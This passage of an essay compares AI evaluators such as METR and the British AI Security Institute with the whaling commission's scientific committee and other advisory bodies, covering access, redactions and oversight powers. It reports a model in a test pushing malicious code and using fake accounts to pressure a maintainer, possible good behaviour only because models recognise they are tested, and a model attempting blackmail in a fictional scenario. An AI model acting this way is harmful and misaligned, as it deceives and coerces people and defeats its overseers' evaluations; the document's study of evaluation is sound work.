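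It is also unclear how consistently the White House applied its policy. If the policy covered every new frontier model, the institute should have received Astra only after the Americans had finished with it. They may have finished by then, but none of the officials quoted said so.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, says that developers could again share models with the institute before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and the president's representatives did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the reason for the reversal is uncertain, as are the exact terms of the original request. The often-quoted gap of 17 days is the time between the newspaper reports of the request and the reversal. Mythos 5.1 had come out more than three weeks before the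 first report.

The institute lost valuable access during that time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, when developers can still fix them before criminals can use them. They conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

In 1958 the whaling scientists could not see data about the industry they were assessing because the industry wanted to protect that data. The British institute's problem was more complicated, because a foreign government could interrupt its access even if the developer, Anthropic, was willing to cooperate.

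### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR had much better access that autumn, but could not publish much of what it saw. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

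METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It stressed the uncertainty and said a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, meaning that if Anthropic now makes two years' progress in one, AI accounts for about four-fifths of the extra year.

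The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's models are less tuned to do well on tests than other companies' models, or because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Anthropic is in the best position to find out which explanation is right, since it trained the models.

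METR found other evidence more persuasive than the index, but it states that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and say whether its findings depended on the removed material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

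Anthropic's reason is plausible, and it isn't only commercial. If AI is already doubling the speed of research at one company, describing how could help its rivals do the same, which would make the danger worse. But the company could give the same reason for withholding almost any strong evidence on this subject, because the data that would show most clearly how AI speeds up research would also be the most useful to a competitor.

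One of the missing parts concerns bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power, that might stop research from getting any faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing return that would prevent further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. Readers therefore have to take this finding on trust, although it matters more for the future than the estimate of current speed.

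Mowshowitz also thinks METR is hinting that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. He may be right, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. The redacted evidence may therefore not be more alarming than what was published.

METR had not always faced such heavy redactions. In early 2026, it assessed the risk of AI agents escaping control inside four companies, including Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where the text says otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The later study dealt with the pace of research, a more commercially sensitive subject, so the comparison does not prove that Anthropic had become more secretive.

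METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

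Anthropic also said in the private version that its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. The public statement therefore summarized the company's best guess fairly, but left out how close that guess was to the company's own threshold. Readers know this only because Anthropic let METR see the private version and publish a comparison.

The whaling scientists of 1958 could not see the catch of each factory ship, so their own understanding suffered. METR, by contrast, saw the important evidence and could give well-informed advice, but outsiders could not check it. This matters little to a reader who trusts METR, but a government that doubts METR, or simply wants to avoid acting, can say that it has not seen the proof.

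### Whether blunt evaluators lose access

Evaluators that depend on developers' goodwill face a dilemma, because harsh criticism may cost them their access and mildness makes the access less useful.

The events of 2026 could be read as a case of an evaluator losing access because it was blunt. In a July test by the British institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both the institute and Anthropic found it the most aggressive model tested. Less than two months after the test, Anthropic left the institute out of testing the next Mythos model.

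Anthropic had reason to be careful about sending Mythos 5.1 abroad, whatever it thought of the institute, because the American government had banned exports of the previous generation over the summer. Jones reports that the ban came because the Commerce Department worried that users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations and said that it needed to coordinate wider access with the same government. These facts support a simpler explanation than punishment, and the order of events does not show that Anthropic was punishing the institute. The White House also made its September request to OpenAI, which had not been involved in the Mythos 5 test.

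METR's experience is also evidence that developers don't simply shut out their critics. In May 2026 METR found significant problems with the rigour of Anthropic's argument about automated research. It said a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions too coarse. Three months later Anthropic let METR begin the study that gave it the deepest access yet, and METR also tested the new model before its September release.

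But METR had criticised Anthropic's reasoning without calling on the company to withdraw a model. In November, METR still agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models had been low. A developer may welcome a strict reviewer who reaches that conclusion, because the strictness makes the reassurance more believable. No one yet knows how the same developer would treat a reviewer who found the risk unacceptable.

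Mild advice did not help the whaling scientists much either. By 1958 they had given cautious advice for four years, and their last two reports had not even named a catch limit. They still did not get the figures for each factory ship, which were valuable to the companies however mild the advice was.

Better evidence about motives would have to come from internal messages, or from a record of which evaluators asked for access, what they received and what they had recently published. If critical reports regularly led to worse access across several developers, retaliation would become a reasonable explanation. One lost invitation that a White House request could explain is not enough to show retaliation.

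### What an adviser can find out alone

Advisers are less vulnerable if they can gather some of the evidence themselves. Whale scientists can count whales at sea, for example. On the high seas, this takes a ship and money but not a whaling company's permission.

A survey ship follows lines chosen in advance while observers record the whales they see. If the ship sails 5,000 kilometres and its observers spot nearly every whale within a kilometre on either side, they have searched 10,000 square kilometres. Seeing 20 whales would mean there are about two per 1,000 square kilometres, or about 10,000 in a region of 5 million square kilometres. Real estimates are less certain because whales dive and gather in groups, and a few lucky sightings can change the result a lot.

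These surveys came too late to help in the disputes of the 1950s. When the Commission began regular Antarctic surveys in 1978/79, it still relied on ships from two whaling governments, Japan and the Soviet Union. A survey also cannot show how many whales there used to be. To estimate that, scientists need to know how many the whalers killed, which they cannot count afterwards.

An AI evaluator can do something similar once a model is on sale. The institute did not need special access to try Claude Fable 5.1, because Anthropic offered it to the public. Testing a released model is also much cheaper than surveying an ocean, and other researchers can repeat the test within days to check the result. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers the model learns in training), evaluators can also remove the safeguards themselves.

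However, Fable 5.1 could not fully stand in for Mythos 5.1, because its safeguards block many requests about biology and cybersecurity, including some harmless ones. If it fails to help with an attack, the evaluator may not know whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguards stopped it, though a success still shows that the model is at least that capable.

This gap covers some of the most serious risks. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company admitted some uncertainty about this. An outsider trying to check this judgement with Fable 5.1 would first have to get past safeguards designed to block such requests.

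Even good results on a released model can be hard to interpret. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the institute's tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that the institute and Anthropic disagreed about the reason. Better training might have made the models less aggressive, or they might have behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested. A factory ship's crew might also behave better with an observer aboard, but that would be welcome because the observer would stay for the whole season, whereas an evaluator's test ends before most of the model's real work begins.

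The two cases differ most in the treatment of unreleased models. Whales live in the open sea whether or not whalers cooperate, but an unreleased model exists only on its developer's computers, where nobody can test it without permission. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, Anthropic's rate of progress had not changed. The acceleration became clear only when METR included the company's internal models in its estimate, and an evaluator with an ordinary customer's account could not have seen those models.

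## How an overruled committee kept or lost influence

Whaling governments and their opponents still rely on the Scientific Committee's science, although the Committee has almost no say in how many whales commercial fleets kill. Its credibility therefore did not fall with its influence, contrary to the bleak argument's third premise that refusal eroded both.

### Credible, relevant and fair

*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash et al., 2003) suggests that research is more likely to affect decisions when it is credible, salient and legitimate. Research is salient if it bears on a choice somebody has to make, and legitimate if the people affected think the process behind it was fair. An accurate count of minke whales is not salient to a government that would forbid the hunt whatever the number. It may also fail to persuade whalers who believe their opponents picked the scientists.

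Judged roughly by these standards, the whaling scientists' advice had a mixed record.

| Advice | Credible? | Relevant to the decision? | Seen as fair? | What the Commission did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic catch, 1954–58 | Disputed | Partly, since it rarely included a figure | Doubtful, since governments chose the scientists | Made a small cut that did not last |
| Fin whale yield, 1963–64 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Refused it, then used later estimates from 1966 |
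| Classes of whale stocks, 1974–82 | Partly, since the rule needed more precision than the data allowed | Yes, while commercial whaling continued | Less and less | Protected depleted stocks, then banned all commercial whaling |
| Formula for commercial catches, from 1993 | Yes | Only to governments willing to allow whaling | Mostly | Accepted it and never used it |
| Limits for subsistence hunts, from 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Followed it |

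The fin whale advice of 1963 did well on all three of Cash and colleagues' conditions, and the Commission still refused it. Cash and colleagues claim only that such advice is more likely to work, so one failure does not refute them, but it shows that the conditions are not enough when a government has a fleet to pay for. The refusal did not destroy the scientists' credibility, since the Commission kept asking them for assessments.

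Since the 1990s the Committee has used the same kind of computer simulation for commercial and subsistence hunts. The Commission follows its advice on subsistence hunts but has never used the commercial formula, so the quality of the science can't explain the difference. A better explanation is that most governments accept subsistence hunting and need to know how many whales hunters can safely take, but many of them reject commercial whaling at any level and so have little use for advice on catch limits.

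Hurd's *Almost Saving Whales* describes how a compromise failed at the Commission's 2010 meeting. The whaling countries would have accepted a new sanctuary in the South Atlantic and legal quotas below their existing catches, and their opponents would have given up the moratorium. Fewer whales would probably have died, but campaigners on both sides attacked the plan. Hurd concludes that the moratorium had become a yes-or-no issue on which its supporters would not compromise. Scientists who can calculate how many whales a hunt can take have little to offer in such a dispute.

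The chairmen who resigned in 1965 and 1993 did so in protest at governments ignoring the Committee's work, and neither complained about the quality of its science.

### The case against Japan's research whaling

The Committee's reviews of research whaling had some of their clearest effects in court. Article VIII of the Whaling Convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales for scientific research, and hunts with a valid permit are exempt from the moratorium. Since 1979 the Convention's Schedule has provided for the Committee to review each proposal before the government issues the permit. The Committee can comment on the proposal but cannot block the permit.

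Japan withdrew its objection to the moratorium in 1986 and began a research hunt in the Antarctic in 1987/88. Over 18 seasons its ships killed more than 6,700 minke whales. A larger programme, JARPA II, followed in 2005 and aimed to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. The Convention allows a government to sell the meat from such hunts, and critics suspected that selling meat was the real purpose.

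The Committee's members disagreed about Japan's research, and the Committee generally does not adopt a majority view when its members are divided. Nick Gales, an Australian government scientist who later chaired the Commission's 2024 meeting, thought manoeuvring inside the Committee had weakened its reviews. He complained in the Australian Antarctic Division's *The laws of whaling* that members often dismissed criticism as politically motivated or a matter of opinion.

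Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, in 2010. It could do so because both countries had already accepted the court's jurisdiction. The court issued its judgment, *Whaling in the Antarctic*, in March 2014. The judges asked whether the design and operation of Japan's research programme were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, and they expected Japan to explain its choices. They declined to decide whether the research was valuable or whether whaling was right.

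Japan had trouble explaining its sample size for minke whales. For example, its scientists wanted to detect changes in the share of mature females that were pregnant. If that share started at 90 per cent and fell at a rate of 1.5 per cent, they calculated that they would need 663 whales a year to detect the change within six years, but only 87 a year to detect it within 12. The research plan gave no reason for using six years for minke whales, and Japan's own expert witness called the choice "arbitrary".

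The plan used a 12-year period for fin whales and humpbacks, but its samples were still too small. The scientists had calculated that measuring one important trend required at least 131 whales of each species a year, but the target was 50. The fleet killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks in seven seasons. Yet Japan kept justifying the large minke catch by the need to study competition among all three species.

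The judges also relied on Japan's dealings with the Scientific Committee. They held that members of the Convention have a duty to cooperate with the Commission and the Committee, and should therefore give due regard to recommendations to consider non-lethal research methods. Japan could not produce a study of whether such methods would have allowed a smaller catch. It had also launched JARPA II in November 2005, about a year before the Committee's final review of the first programme. The judges thought this supported the view that the sample sizes and launch date "were not driven by strictly scientific considerations".

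The Committee had not given the court a clear verdict against the programme. Japan argued in its defence that the Committee had never expressed specific concern about the sample size. So when a divided adviser does not object, this can help the party it is reviewing.

The International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's permits under JARPA II were not "for purposes of scientific research". It ordered Japan to revoke any that remained and to issue no more under that programme. But it found that Japan had met the formal requirement to submit its plan for the Committee's review, so a right to review the plan would not have been enough to stop it. Australia won because the Convention also limited what the permits could be for.

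The *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* argued that evaluating the design of a research plan was the Committee's job, not the court's. Yusuf was right that the Committee had more expertise, but it could only comment, so leaving the evaluation to it would have let Japan decide whether its own permits were lawful.

Later that year the International Whaling Commission brought the ruling into the Committee's work through *Resolution 2014-5* (2014), which recognised that the court's reasoning should inform decisions about granting and evaluating permits. Japan announced a new Antarctic programme in 2015, and its Fisheries Agency answered the court's criticisms one by one, for example by limiting the programme to 12 years with a review after six.

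The judgment ended JARPA II and made Japan give better reasons for its next hunt. Japan gave up Antarctic whaling only when it left the Commission in 2019. Perry, a campaigner at the Environmental Investigation Agency, overlooks the hunt that followed JARPA II in *Is the International Whaling Commission (IWC) a ‘zombie’ organisation* and credits the ruling with forcing Japan to stop whaling in the Antarctic.

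### The formula outside the Commission

In September 2018, the Commission issued a declaration reaffirming the importance of the moratorium. Japan then left the Commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The Committee's advice no longer had a formal route to one of the main whaling governments, but Japan still used the Committee's formula, the Revised Management Procedure, to calculate its catch limits.

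Norway remained a member but had objected to the moratorium, so it could legally set its own quotas. It too used a version of the formula. Hurd reported around 2012 that Norway had the world's largest hunt and that its quota had more than doubled in ten years.

Norway and Japan both chose settings for the formula that allow larger catches than the version the Commission accepted, which limits the credit the Committee can take for their restraint. Nobody outside either country can make its government follow the formula's result, or be sure what quotas it would have set without the formula.

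Their use of the formula is better evidence of its credibility. In the court case, Australia and Japan disagreed about what data the formula needed but agreed that it was conservative and precautionary. A whaling government also has a diplomatic reason to use it, because it can say its quotas come from a method the Commission accepted. Hurd observes that both sides of the dispute use the Commission to justify their conduct, even when trying to escape its rules.

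The procedure may also have influenced fisheries science. Goodman repeats the Commission's view that it "set a new standard in scientific management advice" for marine life. The tuna commission's 2022 procedure for bluefin is similar and came 31 years after the Scientific Committee chose its formula, but this does not prove that the tuna scientists borrowed the idea.

### A wider agenda

Goodman thinks opponents of whaling politicised the Committee by changing its work. In 1976 its agenda had 21 items, mostly about the state of whale populations and advice on quotas. By 2004 it had 26 items, including dolphins and other small species, whale-watching, collisions with ships, and the accidental capture of animals in fishing nets. He says about half the member governments considered these subjects outside the Commission's mandate.

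Goodman traces the change to the governments that joined from the late 1970s to vote for a moratorium and also helped form the simple majorities needed to redirect the Committee. In 2003 the Commission set up a separate Conservation Committee and asked the Scientific Committee to advise it. The 1997 instruction not to consider Southern Hemisphere minke whales under the formula was still in force when he wrote in 2017.

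That instruction is the best evidence for his accusation. It stopped the scientists from answering a question clearly within the treaty's purpose, rather than adding a neglected subject to the agenda. It also spared the Commission an awkward choice, because governments would have had to refuse a specific figure if the Committee had calculated that whalers could safely take some of those minke whales.

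The wider agenda is easier to defend. In 2014 the Commission agreed by consensus to make reviewing threats to whales, dolphins and porpoises a formal duty of the Committee. Goodman also acknowledges that the Committee kept assessing whale stocks and working on the formula.

A study of its reports supports a more moderate account of the change. Galletti Vernazzani, Burkhardt-Holm and colleagues (2017), in *Management and conservation at the International Whaling Commission*, classified 3,259 formal statements in 13 reports from 1986 to 2012. About three-quarters were about basic research, such as whale numbers and movements, while 352 dealt mainly with conservation and 207 with advice on hunting.

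| | 1986 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about conservation | 3 | 46 |
| Statements about hunting | 9 | 14 |
| All statements | 67 | 324 |

Advice on conservation grew quickly, but it did not replace advice on hunting, which also grew slightly even as its share of the total fell. Over the 13 years examined, 18 per cent of the Committee's funding went to work related to hunting and 9 per cent to conservation. These figures understate conservation spending because they leave out a separate voluntary fund for small species, but they are not evidence that the Committee had abandoned its work on hunting.

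Several of the researchers worked for conservation groups and so, like Goodman, had a stake in the matter. They argue that the Committee was responding properly to new dangers from fishing nets, pollution, shipping and climate change. This seems scientifically right, because a committee that studied only whaling would have missed the main danger to many species.

But the new subjects did not necessarily give the Committee more influence. It reviewed the baiji, a river dolphin found only in China's Yangtze, for more than two decades. Its warnings were not always strong, and in 2003 it congratulated the Chinese government on its conservation efforts. By 2007 experts had declared the species functionally extinct. The Committee then expressed "great concern" that governments had made little effort to implement real conservation measures.

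The Committee was more forceful about the vaquita, a small porpoise that lives only in Mexico's Gulf of California and drowns in fishing nets. It first raised concerns in 1990 and eventually called for the immediate removal of all gillnets from the upper gulf. Mexico created reserves in 1993 and 2005 but did not announce a two-year gillnet ban until 2015. About 60 vaquitas remained in 2016, more than 90 per cent fewer than in 1997.

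In these cases the Commission was also only an adviser, because it does not control fishing in Mexican waters or development along the Yangtze. The scientists had moved from subjects the Commission could regulate to subjects where it mostly had to persuade others. Persuasion can still work. Perry says that after a 1990 resolution Japan reduced its hunt of Dall's porpoises from a peak of 40,000 in 1988 to an average of fewer than 15,000 a year over the next decade. But the resolution may not have been the only reason.

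In 2005 Morishita, Japan's former commissioner, joined Goodman in complaining about politics in the Committee. Perry quotes a more recent statement in which he called the Committee's work "one of the most reliable scientific assessments" available through an international system. The two judgements are compatible, because scientists can reach reliable conclusions about the whales they study even when politics determines which whales they study and whether anyone uses the results.

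Scientists also continue to work together across the dispute over whaling. Norway and Iceland belong to a separate North Atlantic body, NAMMCO, which accepts the hunting of marine mammals. In *33rd Council of NAMMCO*, the whaling commission's executive secretary, Rojas Urrego (2026), welcomed the continuing exchange between the two organisations' scientific committees and noted that many experts contribute to both.

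A lack of money may be a greater danger to the Committee. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the Committee's leaders told the Commission in 2024 that their research budget had fallen by 30 per cent and their meeting budget by 62 per cent, and warned that continued cuts would permanently damage the Commission's credibility. At the same meeting, Antigua and Barbuda accused the scientists of "systematically ignoring" the Commission's concerns and drifting away from advice on catches. But the Commission's member governments approve the Committee's work plan, so the complaint should have been directed at them.

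### Whether to close the Commission

In August 2024 Peter Bridgewater, a former chair of the Commission, and three co-authors proposed in the journal *Nature* that governments should disband the Commission. According to Perry, who opposes the idea, they called the moratorium a huge achievement but thought the Commission had done little for the great whales since. They argued that national governments could manage whaling and that another treaty, the Convention on Migratory Species, could warn of falling populations.

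Perry replies that more than a quarter of the 92 species of whales, dolphins and porpoises are threatened with extinction. The Commission has helped train more than 1,850 people in 42 countries to free entangled whales. She argues that its monitoring discourages illegal whaling even where it cannot stop a hunt, and she fears that more countries would begin commercial whaling without the moratorium.

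Bridgewater and his colleagues have a strong case on commercial catches, since Norway, Iceland and Japan already set their own limits. Their case is weaker on subsistence hunts, where catch limits work because both hunting communities and governments that dislike whaling accept the Committee's assessments and the Commission's rules. If each government approved its own hunters' quotas, other countries would have less reason to trust those quotas. Another organisation could take over the scientific work, but it would have to earn the same trust.

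The Commission's latest meeting did not end the stalemate. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reports that all 89 governments sent delegates to Hobart, Australia, from 27 September to 2 October 2026. Five countries, including Antigua and Barbuda, had proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that could have allowed commercial hunting to resume. Grenada, which was not a sponsor, withdrew it on the last day.

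Governments that wanted more protection also failed to pass their main proposal. The Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* (2026) reports that a South Atlantic whale sanctuary, which its supporters have sought since the 1990s, again fell short of the required majority. The campaign group OceanCare's *IWC70* adds that Antigua and Barbuda also tried and failed to prevent a budget increase and to block the budget altogether. The members approved resolutions on stranded whales and collisions with ships. They can still cooperate on such problems, but neither side has the votes to change the rules on commercial whaling.

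### Routes around the developer

The whaling scientists' work reached a court and several national governments without needing a Commission vote. AI evaluators can also try to influence people other than the developer whose model they tested.

The press is the quickest route to influence. For example, XenoSpectrum published an article in 2026 on Claude Mythos 5's conduct in the British institute's July test. Publicity can embarrass a company and alert its customers, but journalists need information they can publish. They could report METR's conclusion that Anthropic's research was speeding up, but not the evidence METR had found most informative, because it was redacted.

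Governments can do more with a finding than the evaluator can, because they may already have powers the evaluator lacks. For instance, the American export ban on Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026 arose from doubts about their safeguards, which evaluators routinely test. Such action seems unusual, however, since the Belfer Center's researchers found only one case in which an adverse finding led to binding action.

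The whaling judgment is a useful guide to how an AI evaluator's findings might matter in court. Australia needed a treaty that limited research whaling, a court with authority over Japan, and evidence that Japan could not justify its catch numbers. An AI evaluator can supply only the evidence. Someone with the right to sue would still have to show that the developer had broken a law, a contract or an enforceable promise. A dated warning could matter a great deal in such a case, even if the evaluator had never advised against release. A vague report could instead help the developer, as Japan tried to benefit from the Committee's failure to object.

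Insurers would need different information, because to price a policy they must estimate how often a model will cause a loss and how much each loss will cost. Claude Opus 4 usually attempted blackmail in one fictional scenario, but that does not show how often a business using the model would face a claim. To inform insurers, an evaluator would have to test the model on tasks like those customers give it and estimate the cost of failure.

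A business buying an AI model mainly wants to know whether the version it is about to install still has a reported flaw. Developers often don't say publicly whether it does. But unlike most evaluators, a large customer can refuse to buy until someone independent has repeated the test.

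## Access rights, duties to reply and powers to stop

Contrary to the bleak argument, lawmakers could keep developers from ignoring AI evaluators without giving evaluators power over decisions. They could give evaluators several weaker powers, some of which have worked well for other advisers. They could also give a public authority the power to stop a release based on evaluators' findings.

### From advice to a veto

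The options between pure advice and regulation are ranked here by how much they restrict the developer.

| Power | What the evaluator gains | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | A legal right to test the model and see relevant data | Ignore the results |
| Right to publish | Freedom to report findings without the developer's approval | Say nothing |
| Duty to reply | A public answer with reasons, by a set date | Refuse, even for a poor reason |
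| Default | A recommendation that holds unless the developer publishes reasons for departing from it | Depart from it openly |
| Power to block | A decision the developer must obey | Appeal, or leave the market |

The stronger powers are worth little without the first one. An evaluator with a veto but no access would be blocking models on guesswork.

Unlike a duty to reply, a default stops the developer from going ahead until it responds. Suppose an evaluator recommends repeating a failed test before release. If the developer has 90 days to reply, it can release the model immediately and send its reasons up to 90 days later. Under a default, it cannot release the model until it has repeated the test or published its reasons for not doing so. Defaults can be powerful, as the long life of the whaling moratorium shows.

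A right to publish helps only if someone acts on the findings. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* doubts that many do. Its writer, drawing on work at the campaign group ControlAI, found explicit warnings about extinction from top AI experts more useful than "decontextualised technical results". That may well be true for a public campaign, but an official deciding what to do about one model needs results for that model.

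### An investigator that cannot regulate

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes, train collisions and other accidents, then recommends changes. It cannot ground an aircraft or write a safety rule, but by its own reckoning recipients have adopted more than 80 per cent of the roughly 15,000 recommendations it has issued since 1967.

The Board can inspect wreckage and records, order witnesses to produce evidence, and publish its reports. Federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply formally to each recommendation within 90 days, saying whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none. A refusal must include detailed reasons, and an acceptance must include a timetable. The Board then publicly grades the response as acceptable or unacceptable. Airlines and manufacturers also receive recommendations, but this duty to reply does not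 cover them.

A dispute over child restraints on aircraft shows the value of a reasoned refusal. Since a crash in Iowa in 1989, the Board has wanted small children to have their own restraints instead of sitting on an adult's lap. The Federal Aviation Administration, which is part of the transport department, declined in 2005 to require this. It argued that some families would drive if they had to buy another seat, and that more children would die on the roads than the rule would save in the air. The Board disagreed, but anyone could see the argument and check the estimates behind it.

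The Board had less success when its advice was expensive to follow, because publicity and the duty to reply were not enough to overcome the cost. After a collision in Connecticut in 1969, it began recommending systems that stop trains automatically. Congress did not require them until October 2008, a month after a collision in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in December 2020.

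The adoption rate should therefore be read with some caution. It counts easy changes alongside difficult ones, and the Board itself judges what counts as adoption. It also isn't comparable with the Belfer Center's count of developers' public responses, because many AI findings come with no recommendation. Still, the Board's record is hard to reconcile with the claim that an adviser without decision power will inevitably be ignored.

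Congress deliberately separated investigation from regulation. The Board began inside the Department of Transportation, and a 1974 law made it fully independent because it often had to criticise the department's rules and inspectors. An AI institute that approved models would face a similar conflict, because it would be investigating its own mistake if a model it had approved later proved dangerous.

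### Fish quotas, drugs and carbon budgets

European Union fisheries ministers meet every December to set catch limits for the north-east Atlantic. Beforehand, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, a scientific body with 20 member countries, publishes the catch it advises for each stock. Griffin Carpenter and colleagues compared the limits with the advice in *Landing the blame* (2016). Between 2001 and 2015 the ministers set limits about 20 per cent above the advice on average, and about seven limits in ten exceeded it. The excess shrank over the period.

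The scientists had published clear numbers, but ministers still exceeded them in closed negotiations where each had a reason to seek a larger catch for their own country. This looks a lot like Antarctic whaling, except that an EU government cannot exempt its fleet from a catch limit by objecting, as a whaling government could. If the scientists had set the limits, they would have bound every fleet, at least in law. The bleak argument's second premise, that advice is refused because the adviser lacks decision power, therefore fits European fisheries better than whaling.

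Ministers also accepted a rule in advance. A 2013 reform required them to reduce fishing by 2020 to a level that would produce the maximum sustainable yield. They missed the deadline for some stocks, though overfishing in the region had declined by then.

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is unsure about a drug, it can ask a committee of outside experts to vote on the evidence, but it does not have to follow the vote. Audrey Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that the FDA disagreed with about 22 per cent of its committees' recommendations from 2008 to 2015, and was stricter than the committee in roughly three-quarters of those cases.

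C. Joseph Ross Daval and colleagues (2023) looked at 2010 to 2021 and found a less cautious agency. Approval followed 97 per cent of favourable votes and about a third of unfavourable ones. The two studies' findings may differ less than they seem to, because the agency sometimes rejects a drug at first and approves it after seeing better data.

The FDA's best-known refusal to follow its advisers concerned aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020 no committee member voted to accept the drug's more favourable trial as primary evidence that it worked. The FDA approved it in June 2021 anyway, and three members resigned. Their protest resembles those of the whaling committee's chairmen in 1965 and 1993, but they were advising a different kind of body. The FDA has its own scientists, earns nothing from selling the drug and can keep it off the market, whereas an AI evaluator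 usually advises the company that wants to sell the product.

The FDA also chooses when to consult its advisory committees. Daval and colleagues counted 50 committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. An adviser whose advice is never refused can still lose influence if the decision-maker stops asking for it. AI evaluators that depend on invitations can lose influence in the same way.

Britain's Climate Change Act (2008) comes close to making the independent Climate Change Committee's advice the default. Ministers must publish their reasons if they set a carbon budget, a five-year cap on the country's emissions, at a different level from the one the committee recommends. They set each of the first six budgets at the recommended level. However, a budget is a commitment about later years, and in 2024 the committee found credible plans for only a third of the cuts needed to meet the country's 2030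 target. The duty to explain seems to have done much more to keep budgets at the recommended level than to secure the policies needed to meet them.

### Mechanisms borrowed from other industries

AI faces less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. After counting developers' responses, the Belfer Center researchers compared evaluation organisations with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that developers might respond more consistently if AI had formal mechanisms, modelled on those industries, for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up.

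None of those mechanisms requires the evaluator to hold a veto. Verification might be the easiest improvement. Apollo never got to repeat its tests on the final Claude Opus 4, and METR has not checked OpenAI's patches to its monitoring system. A rule letting evaluators rerun any failed test on the version the developer means to release would address Apollo's case. It would take a few days of an evaluator's time and would not change who makes the release decision.

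The comparison may also overstate how well the mechanisms work on their own. Food, drug and finance companies answer inspectors partly because a regulator can recall the product, refuse a licence or impose a fine. A company that knew it faced no such action might answer the same letter more slowly. Even the transportation board sends many of its recommendations to an agency that can order airlines to comply.

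### The European Union's alert system

The EU already has a law that separates the scientists who raise an alarm from the officials who can act on it. Under its AI Act (2024), the sequence for a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, goes roughly like this:

1. A scientific panel of independent experts suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. It sends a reasoned warning, called a qualified alert, to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.
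2. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer. If these do not settle the matter, it may evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. It may require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. If the developer does not comply, the Commission may fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

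Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later, and companies got an extra year to bring older models into line. The powers are only a few months old, so it is too early to judge whether officials will use them against a major developer.

The panel cannot stop a model, and under the Act the Commission "may" act on an alert, so officials can decline. If they did not act on its alerts, the panel would be in much the same position as the whaling scientists. But those officials would have no model of their own to sell, and they would already have the legal power to act.

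The right to test is less definite. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they meet the law, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes this gap and reports that evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their conclusions less reliable. The vague wording leaves developers a lot of discretion over what to share. The Whaling Convention gave governments similar discretion, since it required them to pass on scientific information only as far as practicable.

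### Britain's missing powers

Britain has the largest of the government evaluators but no comparable law. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praises the AI Security Institute and warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or "action when public and company safety assessments differ". It finds ten gaps in the country's rules:

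1. No definition of which harms and risks are acceptable
2. No statutory power to obtain access to models
3. No independent verification of developers' safety claims
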